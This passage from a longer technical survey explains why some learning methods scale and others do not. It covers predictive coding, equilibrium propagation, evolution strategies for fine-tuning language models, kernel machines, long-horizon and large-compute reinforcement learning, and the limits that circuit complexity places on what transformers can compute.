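Training pulls the output toward the correct answer, and all the activities shift in small steps until the energy is as low as possible. This spreads the output error through the network as a mismatch at every layer. Each weight then changes to reduce the mismatch at its own layer, so the learning rule is local.

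Settling takes most of the computation. The pull on the output takes about as many steps to reach the first layer as there are layers, and every step updates every layer. The work per example therefore grows roughly with the square of the depth, while backpropagation's grows in proportion to the depth. On ordinary chips, a 100-layer network would need something like 100 times as much computation as it would with backpropagation.

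Depth also makes the settling less reliable. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) showed in *μPC* that the energy becomes badly conditioned as networks get wider and especially as they get deeper. It then resembles a long, narrow valley whose steep walls force the steps to be short, so progress along the floor is slow. They also found that activities vanish or explode as they move up through a deep predictive coding network. This problem is familiar in ordinary networks, but predictive coding researchers had largely ignored it.

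μPC fixes only the second problem, by rescaling each layer with an extension of muP to depth. That was enough to train 128-layer residual networks to about 98 percent accuracy on MNIST and 89 percent on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had trained such a deep network with a local rule before. A network doesn't need 128 layers to recognize digits, so these results show that great depth no longer prevents training, but they don't yet show that local rules can make use of that depth.

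Equilibrium propagation is more general, because it applies to any system that settles into a state of low energy, including some electrical circuits. The network settles twice, once with the output nudged slightly toward the correct answer and once with it nudged slightly away. If C is the error at the output, β is the strength of the nudge and F = E + βC is the total energy, then for each weight w

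gradient ≈ (1/2β) · [∂F/∂w after nudging toward − ∂F/∂w after nudging away]

As β shrinks, this estimate approaches the gradient that backpropagation computes. But if β is too small, the nudge disappears in rounding errors before it reaches the early layers.

In June 2026, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier combined predictive coding with equilibrium propagation in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. Their 10-layer convolutional network left the right answer out of its top five guesses for 13.23 percent of full-size ImageNet pictures, compared with 12.20 percent for the same network trained by backpropagation. Previous work on equilibrium propagation had stopped at ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

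One of their comparisons shows how small tasks can mislead. The usual way to train predictive coding networks is to set the outputs directly to values closer to the correct answer. The alternative is to nudge them through the energy. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the two approaches did about equally well, so that result alone gave no reason to change the standard method. On the shrunken ImageNet, nudging was clearly better when combined with the right measure of error.

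Local rules can therefore now handle ImageNet, but ten layers is few by present standards. Kerjan and colleagues left deep residual networks with batch normalization to future work, expecting much longer settling times. None of these experiments trained a large language model. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, suggests that local rules may become practical at scale only on analog or brain-like chips, where the chip's physical dynamics could settle the network. But Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether hardware could run predictive coding's dynamics efficiently.

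### Evolution strategies and the cost of guessing

Evolution strategies avoid the backward pass entirely. The computer makes N copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores every copy on the task. It then moves the original weights toward the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

θ ← θ + (α/N) · Σ Z_i ε_i

Here θ is the list of all the weights, ε_i is the noise in copy i, and α sets the size of the update. Z_i is copy i's score minus the average score, divided by the spread of the scores. The method needs only scores, so it works even when the reward is just "right" or "wrong" at the end of a long answer. It also saves the memory that backpropagation uses to store intermediate results.

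Each score gives information about only one direction in the space of weights, and a model with d weights has d independent directions. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that, if the score changes linearly for small changes in the weights, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient for a weight matrix with d entries is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient. The error grows in proportion to the number of weights and shrinks only in proportion to the number of copies, N.

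*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fact for a single update. On average, an update moves a model with d weights a distance α in the useful direction and about α√(d/N) in irrelevant ones, where N is the number of copies. The irrelevant part is about 17 times as long as the useful part with 3 million weights and 10,000 copies, and about 15,000 times as long with 7 billion weights and 30 copies. Making the two parts equal in the larger model would take about 7 billion copies per update, whereas backpropagation finds all the derivatives with about as much computation as a few forward passes.

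This seemed to rule out evolution strategies for large language models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) then used them to fine-tune all the weights of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 copies of each model. The main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, for example making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, compared with at most 32.5 percent using GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question.

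The size of that lead is doubtful. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) repeated the comparison with a different implementation of GRPO and found that evolution strategies scored within 3 to 4 percentage points of it. The paper also found that evolution strategies make models lose earlier abilities. Still, performing about as well as GRPO is far better than the formula suggests.

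In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues reduced the computation needed to run many copies of a model. Random noise for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights normally takes about 16.8 million random numbers per copy. They generated the noise by multiplying a random column by a random row, which takes 8,192 numbers and lets all the copies share most of the computation. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with many copies. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that restricting the noise to this form adds only 0.098 percent to the variance of the estimates at this width.

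Sarkar and colleagues used this method to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 12 hours on 32 graphics cards. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, rose from 13 to 30 percent.

They also trained a language model from scratch, a small recurrent network with six layers of 256 units. With about a million copies, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, slightly better than the 3.58 of a transformer of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data. Training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training the transformer. With only two copies, the result was much worse. Evolution strategies now work for fine-tuning models of up to 14 billion parameters, but nobody in this line of work has pretrained a large language model with them.

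### Why pretraining may make the difference

Thirty copies can improve a model with billions of weights, even though a tiny untrained model needs vastly more. The most likely explanation is that most of the noise does no harm in a pretrained model. Suppose only 1,000 of the 7 billion directions affect performance on the task. The noise in the update is as long as before, but nearly all of it lies in directions that make no difference. The noise in the 1,000 directions that matter is only about √(1,000/30), or 6, times as long as the useful part of the update, and over hundreds of steps the useful parts add up while the noise largely cancels.

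*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that pretrained models can be fine-tuned effectively by adjusting only a few directions, each a combination of many weights. Qiu and colleagues offered this as a possible reason for their own method's success. A network with random weights has nearly everything still to learn, so presumably many more directions matter, and the noise hurts. Nobody has tested this cleanly by comparing pretrained and untrained networks of the same size on the same task.

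Another theory is that a pretrained model is surrounded by better ones. According to *Neural Thickets* (2026), random changes to a small model's weights almost never improve it at a task, but a large, well-pretrained model has many nearby weight settings that do better at particular tasks. Picking the best of many randomly altered copies and letting them vote on answers did about as well as standard fine-tuning. However, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced these gains without changing any weights. It added a random bias to the model's output scores, selected the best versions and let those vote, which matched or beat the original method on most reasoning tasks. The gains from voting are therefore weak evidence that better models surround a pretrained one.

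Dailey and colleagues found another reason to doubt that evolution strategies depend on finding better models by chance. Partway through training, nearly all 30 noisy copies were worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. If the original scores 50 and the copies score between 41 and 43, the update still moves toward the copies that scored 43. The noise has nearly the same length in every copy, so it lowers each score by about the same amount, and the remaining differences show which directions help. The same thing happened in an untrained network of 60,000 weights that learned to recognize digits. This mechanism explains how the method can work at all, while pretraining may explain why so few copies are enough.

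### Kernel machines

Kernel machines, of which support vector machines are the best known, were among the strongest general learning methods of the 1990s and 2000s. They have no layers. A kernel machine stores training examples x_1 to x_n and predicts by comparing a new input x with each of them:

f(x) = Σ a_i · k(x, x_i)

The designer chooses the kernel k, a formula for similarity, before training, and training finds the numbers a_i. A common choice, the Gaussian kernel, equals 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they get further apart. For many kernel machines, the best a_i have a single solution that standard algebra can compute exactly, so vanishing gradients and unlucky starting weights are not a problem.

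However, the direct form of the calculation uses a table of the similarity between every pair of training examples. For 10,000 examples, the table has 100 million entries and takes 0.8 gigabytes at 8 bytes each, which fits on a laptop. For 10 million examples, it has 100 trillion entries and takes 800 terabytes. With a thousand times as much data, the table takes a million times as much memory, and solving the equations exactly takes about a billion times as much computation.

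Engineers can avoid most of this computation by comparing each input with a few thousand reference points instead of with every example. The other weakness, that the Gaussian kernel compares pictures pixel by pixel, is harder to remove. A photograph of a cat and the same photograph shifted by 20 pixels may count as very different. More training examples change the a_i but never the kernel, so the machine can't learn to ignore position and has to store cats in many positions instead. A neural network can learn features in its early layers that make the later comparison easy.

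With enough examples, a Gaussian kernel machine can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, but the number of examples required can be impractically large. If a function depends irregularly on ten variables and each must be sampled at ten levels, covering every combination takes 10 billion examples. Kernel machines are still useful for small datasets where the designer knows which similarities matter.

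A very wide neural network can also behave like a kernel machine with a fixed kernel, because under some scalings of the weights its internal features hardly change during training. According to Innocenti and colleagues, this problem partly motivated muP, which keeps networks learning features as width grows.

### What would show a limit in principle

A claim that a method does not scale usually applies to the recipe used at the time. The 2018 recipe for local learning rules included certain networks, settings and ways of delivering the error signal, and changing these brought the error rate on ImageNet close to that of backpropagation. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) gives a smaller example. Training with only two copies of the model and right-or-wrong rewards often failed. The cause was often the step that divides scores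 by their spread, although the small number of copies appeared to be at fault. With two copies, this step turns any difference in score, even one from a single lucky answer, into the same full-sized update. Without it, two copies were enough to improve several models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that already had some skill at the task.

A proof would be stronger evidence if it concerned the right quantity. The formula for the noise in evolution strategies correctly shows that 30 copies cannot give an accurate gradient for billions of weights, but it was a mistake to infer that 30 copies could not improve the model. To establish a limit, a proof would have to show that, under conditions that hold for real models and tasks, every version of a method needs an impractical amount of data or computation to reach a given level of performance.

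Short of a proof, researchers could train a method at many sizes, tune it at each one, and check whether it falls further behind backpropagation as size increases, even after they change the network, optimizer and settings. The comparison of LSTMs with transformers did part of this, but the 2018 ImageNet test used only one size of network. Feedback alignment has the worst record of the local rules, with errors above 90 percent in three different networks, but those tests did not measure how its shortfall changed with size.

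Some causes of failure are part of a method's definition, so removing them means switching to a different method. Engineers can shrink a kernel machine's table of similarities and still have a kernel machine. But if they let training change the features, as a neural network does, the kernel is no longer fixed and they are using a different method.

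## Reinforcement learning over long tasks and at large compute

Evolution strategies learn only from the score of each altered copy of the model, while reinforcement learning also uses the decisions that led to the score. The model, often called an agent, makes a series of decisions, called an episode, and receives a reward. Training then makes the decisions that led to high rewards more likely. For a language model, each decision is a token, and the reward is often 1 if the final answer passes an automated check and 0 otherwise. The horizon is the number of decisions between the start of the task and its reward. Longer horizons and larger compute budgets cause different problems.

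### How much one reward can teach

A reward that can only be 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. It carries less when the result is easier to guess. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average number of bits per episode is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

That is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.1 and 0.08 at p = 0.01. The model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always solves.

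Next-token prediction supplies far more information than a pass-or-fail reward. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 bits, but a trained model can usually narrow down the choice, so it gains less from seeing the true token. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to about 2.9 bits per token. If a language model writes 10,000 tokens before a program marks its answer right or wrong, it gets at most 1 bit, whereas 10,000 tokens of text would have given it up to 29,000. A million pass-or-fail episodes, however long, supply no more information than about 350,000 tokens of text, the length of a few novels.

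These figures are upper limits and don't show how much a model learns. Part of the 2.9 bits is noise (the floor E in the loss formula), and much of the rest concerns things like the exact wording of forum comments, whereas every bit of reward concerns success at the task. A pretrained model may also need very few bits, since choosing the best of 1,000 approaches it already knows takes only 10. This may be why reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming even though each episode provides so little information. The limit probably matters more for broad capabilities, because text covers thousands of subjects and a reward covers only the task at hand.

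A single reward also doesn't show which decisions led to it. The simplest methods make every token of a successful answer more likely, including mistakes that the model corrected later. The useless changes tend to cancel out over many episodes, but longer tasks add more of them, so training needs more episodes.

### How errors accumulate over the horizon

One way around this is to train a network to predict the reward still to come. Each decision then gets feedback at once, because the prediction rises or falls. Richard Sutton described the standard method, temporal-difference learning, in 1988. In the version called Q-learning, the network estimates a value Q, the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given situation. Each recorded step supplies a target for the estimate:

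target = r + γ · max Q(next situation, next action)

Here r is the reward for the step, and max selects the next action with the highest estimated value. The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training moves Q toward the target. Once the estimates are right one step from the goal, they provide correct targets for situations two steps away, and so on back to the start.

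Q-learning can reuse any recorded step, regardless of what produced it or how the episode ended. Methods such as GRPO need new episodes from the current model. A language model can generate these quickly, but *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a blog post by a robot-learning researcher, points out that a robot would need months to produce as many samples.

The target contains the network's own estimate, so an error in the estimate for the next situation carries over into the target for the current one, and the network adds a new error when it learns that target. If each step adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction and γ = 1, the total error is 1 after 100 steps and 40 after 4,000. Errors are often in the same direction because max tends to select the action that the network overestimates most. A lower γ limits the buildup but also gives distant rewards less weight. A reward 1,000 steps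 away counts for 0.004 percent of its value at γ = 0.99, compared with 37 percent at γ = 0.999.

Next-token prediction doesn't have this problem, because its target is the token that actually came next. The blog post concludes that current Q-learning does not scale to tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions.

### Four robot tasks and a billion recorded steps

More data or a larger network might overcome these errors. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this on four simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm moves eight cubes to chosen positions. In two others, it solves a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, where the effects of the presses interact. In the last, a humanoid robot finds its way through a giant maze. The methods learned from recordings of scripted robots moving cubes, pressing buttons or wandering at random. These recordings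 contained up to one billion steps (transitions), a thousand times the usual amount. Park and colleagues supplied exact positions instead of camera images so that visual perception would not be an obstacle.

None of the four standard methods tested could solve all four tasks. On the task with eight cubes, all four scored zero at every amount of data. On the 20-button puzzle, a method called IQL scored 20 percent with 10 million transitions and 19 percent with a billion. With both amounts of data, it reached one of the five test goals almost every time and never reached the other four.

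Larger networks helped somewhat on some tasks, but even one with 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, did not master the tasks. Transformers, larger batches, lower learning rates and training for five times as long did not solve the problem either. The recordings were probably adequate, because the same methods scaled well on recordings from the same scripts when the tasks involved only two cubes or 16 buttons.

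Park and colleagues built a combination-lock task to isolate the effect of the horizon. The task has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row, each with two possible actions. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point at every step until it reaches the end.

They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 actual rewards before it relies on an estimate:

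target = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆₄ + max Q(situation 64 steps later, next action)

In a lock with 4,096 states, information from the end then reaches the start in 64 stages instead of about 4,096. Both versions have the same correct values, so the network has to memorize the same amount in each. Park and colleagues also gave each version the kind of recorded data that suited it best.

The one-step version's success fell faster as the lock got longer. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and the gap grew with distance from the end. An engineer watching only the training error would therefore have seen little sign of the problem. Changing the network's size or the learning rate helped little or not at all.

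The lock's scoring makes these errors especially harmful near the start. With 4,096 states, the right action in the first state leads to a total of −4,095, and the wrong one leads to −4,096 because it wastes only one step. The network has to distinguish these two values at the start, where its errors are largest.

### What a shorter horizon fixes

Park and colleagues then shortened the horizon on the robot tasks. One way was to use targets that span 25 or 50 steps. Another was to split the decisions between two networks, one that picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and one that picks the movements to reach it. Their own method, SHARSA, does both. It proposes 32 subgoals, chooses the one with the highest estimated value and imitates the recorded movements that lead there. The table gives success rates in percent with a billion transitions. SAC+BC, a standard method, combines temporal-difference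 learning with imitation of the recordings.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| SAC+BC with multi-step targets | 0 | 71 | 36 |
| Imitation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation with subgoals | 27 | 5 | 4 |
| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 |

The first two rows use networks of the same size and the same recordings, but multi-step targets raised the score on the 20-button puzzle from 16 to 71 percent. The lower score was therefore a failure of the training procedure, the first of the three conditions, since a network of that size could represent a better solution and the data were sufficient to learn it. In the maze, the same change raised success from 36 to 91 percent with 100 million transitions.

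Accumulating errors can't fully explain the cube results. Imitation doesn't train on targets computed from its own estimates, yet it failed completely on the cubes until it had subgoals. Park and colleagues argue that the function for choosing the right movement toward a distant goal is very complicated to learn, even for a network with perfect estimates of value. Subgoals divide it into two simpler functions.

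Even SHARSA doesn't improve reliably with more data. Its success rate on the cubes was 36 percent with 100 million transitions and 21 percent with a billion. Setting a fixed number of steps per target also shortens the horizon only by a constant factor. With 64-step targets, a task of a million steps still has more than 15,000 stages over which errors can accumulate.

Longer targets also have a drawback when the data are fixed recordings. If a robot made a good first move and blundered ten steps later, a 25-step target counts the blunder against the first move. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) notes that this makes it unclear whose behavior the estimated values describe. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can destroy information needed to identify the best behavior, so that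 no algorithm could recover it. For example, an algorithm can't tell a reliable route from one that worked by luck if the record keeps only the two ends of a 50-step stretch. Neither paper disputes that shorter horizons can help.

### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

Most networks in reinforcement learning for control tasks have only two to five layers, partly because earlier researchers gained little from adding more. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from adding layers with a different method, contrastive reinforcement learning, which the team used to train agents to reach goals in simulation. In this method, one part of the system, the critic, learns to pick out which of many situations came later in the same episode. Another part, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates as leading to the goal.

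This avoids both problems described above. The critic's targets come from what actually happened, so errors don't pass backward from one estimate to the next. Each example can also provide several bits, since picking the right situation out of 512 would provide up to 9 bits.

Wang and colleagues used residual connections and normalization to keep training stable as they increased network depth from 4 layers to 64 in ten environments, and further in the hardest. They measured performance as the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near the goal. This number rose by a factor of 2 to 5 in robot-arm tasks, more than 20 in some long mazes, and more than 50 in tasks with a humanoid body. The largest ratios partly reflect very low starting scores, since a score with a maximum of 1,000 can grow 50-fold only if it starts at 20 or below.

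The gains often came in jumps at particular depths, such as 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself toward the goal, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. In a maze with a wall, a humanoid with a 64-layer network still collapsed, but one with 256 layers learned to vault the wall. Performance in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although only the critic was that deep. The actor had 512 layers because its loss exploded at the start of training when it had more.

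It is hard to say why deeper networks help an agent, because an agent that moves better also visits more places and collects better data. Wang and colleagues therefore trained three networks at once. A collector explored and saved its experience, while a deep and a shallow learner trained only on that experience. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments they tested, but both learners did badly when the collector was shallow.

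So depth improved both exploration and learning from the same data. Wang and colleagues attribute the improved learning to expressivity, but the experiment can't rule out that a shallow network could represent the solution and failed to learn it. In either case, a larger agent produces different data, so model size and data are no longer the separate quantities they are in the loss formula for text.

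Adding depth also took fewer parameters than adding width. A layer that connects w units to w others has w² weights, so the parameter count grows with the square of the width but only linearly with the depth. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the paper's example is right: about 35 million parameters for 4 layers of 2,048 units and 2 million for 32 layers of 256.) In all three environments where both were tested, 8 layers of 256 units beat 4 layers of 2,048, with roughly a thirtieth of the weights.

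Deeper networks also did better on longer routes. After training only on goals up to 3 units away, 4-layer networks could reach a new goal 4 units away, while 64-layer networks sometimes reached the farthest goal, about 6 units away. Reaching these goals required combining short routes the networks had learned into a longer one.

These results depend heavily on the learning method. In the same environments, temporal-difference methods gained nothing from more than 4 layers and sometimes got worse. Contrastive learning gained little from depth when Wang and colleagues trained the agent on fixed recordings instead of letting it explore.

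### The ceiling on rewards for language models

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly avoids temporal-difference targets, so it escapes the buildup of errors that they cause. The open question there has been how much a larger budget buys. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it, where a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics chip. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 problems held back for testing. They fitted the share of correct answers, R, with a curve:

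R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

C is the compute spent so far on reinforcement learning, R_0 is the starting score, and R_max is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and the exponent s sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a hypothetical model starts at a score of 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and an exponent of 1. At 2,000 hours it scores 0.4. At 18,000 hours, C_mid/C is 1/9, so the model has made nine tenths of its possible gain and scores 0.56. At 198,000 hours it has made 99 percent of the gain and scores about 0.596. This last elevenfold increase in compute adds less than four percentage points. With an exponent of 2, the model would already score about 0.595 at 18,000 hours.

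In the loss formula for pretraining, a model's size limits how far more text can help. Khatri and colleagues found that the performance ceiling in reinforcement learning also depended on the training recipe. Longer answers, larger batches and a different update formula all raised it. Some of these changes slowed progress at first, so a short comparison would have made the worse recipe look better. A larger model also raised the ceiling. Llama-4 Scout, which uses only some of its weights for each token, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

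One of the largest improvements came from more precise arithmetic. Some chips generate answers while others update the model, so the answers come from a slightly older version of it. Training corrects for this using the ratio of the probabilities that the new and old versions give each token. But the two groups of chips run different programs, which round numbers differently. If one program computes a probability as 0.010 and the other computes the same probability as 0.011, the ratio is off by about 10 percent, as if the model had changed. Computing the last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

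In the final recipe, called ScaleRL, the same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped Scout. Removing most other parts of the recipe one at a time also changed the ceiling little, and mainly affected how fast the model approached it. So 0.52 was the estimated limit of a recipe with a numerical fault that other changes could also make harmless, not a limit on what reinforcement learning could do with this model.

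ScaleRL also avoids some episodes that carry no information. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and training compares each answer's score with the average. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, so ScaleRL leaves it out of the update. Once the model solves a problem at least 90 percent of the time, ScaleRL permanently drops it.

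Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. For Scout, they predicted performance at 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000. These forecasts are good, but they cover a two- or threefold increase in compute, and a scalable procedure has to keep improving over many tenfold increases. The curve also describes success on problems from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, scores on other tests stopped improving while scores on these problems were still rising, so these scores can't be used as a measure of general capability.

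### How well the curves predict larger runs

Later studies mostly support the shape of the curve but give reasons to doubt the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives similar curves from a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. The simplest case explains the shape. If only one of two strategies works and the model picks it with probability p, training pushes the model toward it with a strength proportional to p(1 − p). The push is weak when the model picks the good strategy 1% of the time, about 25 times stronger when it picks each strategy half the time, and weak again when it picks the good one almost every time.

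Cheng and colleagues proved that an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute can both approximate this process over limited ranges. The straight line has no ceiling, so a good fit to the S-shaped curve over part of a run doesn't prove that a ceiling is near. Their predictions of later performance from fitted curves varied in reliability with the training problems and the subject of the test.

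Short runs also make the ceiling hard to estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the runs within its budget revealed little about where the ceiling lay, so it measured the curve's local slope instead. The invented model above shows how this can happen. Suppose a second model also starts at 0.2 with an exponent of 1, but has a ceiling of 0.8 and a midpoint of 3,400 hours. Up to 1,000 hours, the two models' scores differ by less than 0.004, which ordinary noise would hide. By 18,000 hours, the second model scores about 0.70 and the first 0.56. Khatri and colleagues found that the fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02 across three repeated runs of ScaleRL, but those runs lasted long enough to approach the ceiling. Their early comparisons of recipes, which often lasted only about 4,000 hours, are less reliable.

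The longest extrapolation comes from games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game. Their formulas predicted good settings, the best model size and the resulting performance for runs with up to 100 times as much compute. The largest run, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, set a record of 54.0 percent on Craftax. In both games, the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.44, not far from the power of about 0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text, where model size and data should grow equally.

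The average game score did not extrapolate, however, so Zheng and colleagues replaced it with an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. They tested every pair of agents on the same levels and counted the higher scorer on each level as the winner. In Starpilot, each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points, which on the usual Elo scale means beating the agent trained with less compute on about 80 percent of levels. Because a win by one point counts as much as a win by a thousand, the rating can be used to predict which agent will do better, but not what it will be able to do.

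Although this trend was smooth, the best model size in Craftax shrank over part of the range as compute grew. Zheng and colleagues connect this to ray interference, in which learning one part of a task holds back learning another. They conclude that scaling laws need not exist for every environment. Engineers therefore have to test whether results on a new kind of task follow a regular curve before they can forecast them.

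## What a network can compute in one pass and with written steps

The failures described so far arose mainly in training. A network can also fail because no setting of its weights performs the task, in which case a better optimizer, more data or a longer run will not help. The second of the three conditions therefore concerns expressivity, the set of computations an architecture can carry out with some setting of its weights.

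### A task that one layer cannot represent

The single-layer perceptron, a design from the late 1950s, has no hidden layers. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. The weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy one condition for each possible pair of inputs:

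- for 0 and 0: b ≤ 0
- for 1 and 0: w₁ + b > 0
- for 0 and 1: w₂ + b > 0
- for 1 and 1: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two outer ones gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy all four conditions. A perceptron can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, however many examples it is trained on.

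Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits of this kind famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Adding a hidden layer with two units removes this limit. One unit turns on when at least one input is 1, the other turns on when both are, and the output is 1 when only the first is on.

### Why a wide enough network is not an answer

Around 1989, mathematicians proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired, if the layer is wide enough. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) notes that transformers have a similar guarantee but still face sharp limits on what they can compute. The guarantee does not rule out these limits, or settle the second condition, because it leaves two things out.

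One is the size of the network. A function of 50 yes-or-no inputs has a table of 2⁵⁰ rows, about 1.1 quadrillion, and each row can hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2 to the power of 2⁵⁰ different functions. A network whose weights take up B bits can compute at most 2^B of them, so most of these functions need about a quadrillion bits of weights, or 70 trillion weights of 16 bits each. The functions people care about have far more structure than a random table, but the theorem does not show which of them a network of reasonable size can compute.

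The guarantee also holds for an input length fixed before the network is chosen, but a language model has to use the same weights for a ten-word question and a 100,000-word document. Researchers therefore ask how much a network has to grow as its input gets longer.

### Circuits of fixed depth

Boolean circuits are a good tool for this question. They come from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A circuit consists of gates that compute simple functions of 0s and 1s, such as AND, OR and NOT. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so researchers study families with one circuit for each input length n.

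TC0 is the class of problems that such families can solve with the same depth at every input length. The number of gates may grow as a polynomial in n, such as n³. Gates may have any number of inputs and may include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Adding up a list of numbers is in TC0. NC1 allows only gates with one or two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n. (Logarithms are to base 2, so log n is about 10 for a thousand inputs and about 20 for a million.) Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

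Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0 (TC0 ≠ NC1), but nobody had proved this when Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* in August 2026. The survey lists as open even whether TC0 equals P, the presumably much larger class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

A transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0. The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. An attention layer compares each position with the earlier ones, and all these comparisons can happen at once. For an input of n tokens, it then averages up to n numbers, and a circuit with majority gates can do this in a fixed number of levels. If each layer becomes, say, 20 levels of gates, a 32-layer transformer becomes a circuit of depth 640, whether it reads a hundred tokens or a million.

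This argument allows the numbers inside the network about log n bits, just enough to give every position its own number. Real chips use a fixed number of bits and round after every addition. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that this restricts the transformer further, to a class called AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates. These circuits cannot determine whether a long string contains an even number of 1s.

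### The shell game

State tracking means following a situation through a series of updates. For example, suppose a ball is under the cup in position 1 of a row of five. If someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, the ball moves to position 3, then to position 5, and stays there. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, the ball ends up in position 3.

Some state tracking is easy for a transformer. A light switch that starts off is on if people have flipped it an odd number of times, so a network can count the flips in parallel and ignore their order. It can't use this shortcut for the cups, because the order of the swaps matters. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that a very simple conversion turns any problem in NC1 into a series of rearrangements of five objects. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses this task as its test case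 for that reason. If a fixed-depth transformer could follow shell games of every length, it could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. If the classes are different, no such transformer exists, however it is trained. With four cups or fewer, the task breaks down into stages of counting, and TC0 is enough.

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) found the same structure in more familiar tasks. One is following a story in which five people keep trading coins, and another is following a program that keeps swapping the values of its variables. In chess, a sequence of 12 moves can swap two pieces, so following a long game is just as hard if the record gives only each move's starting and ending squares. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

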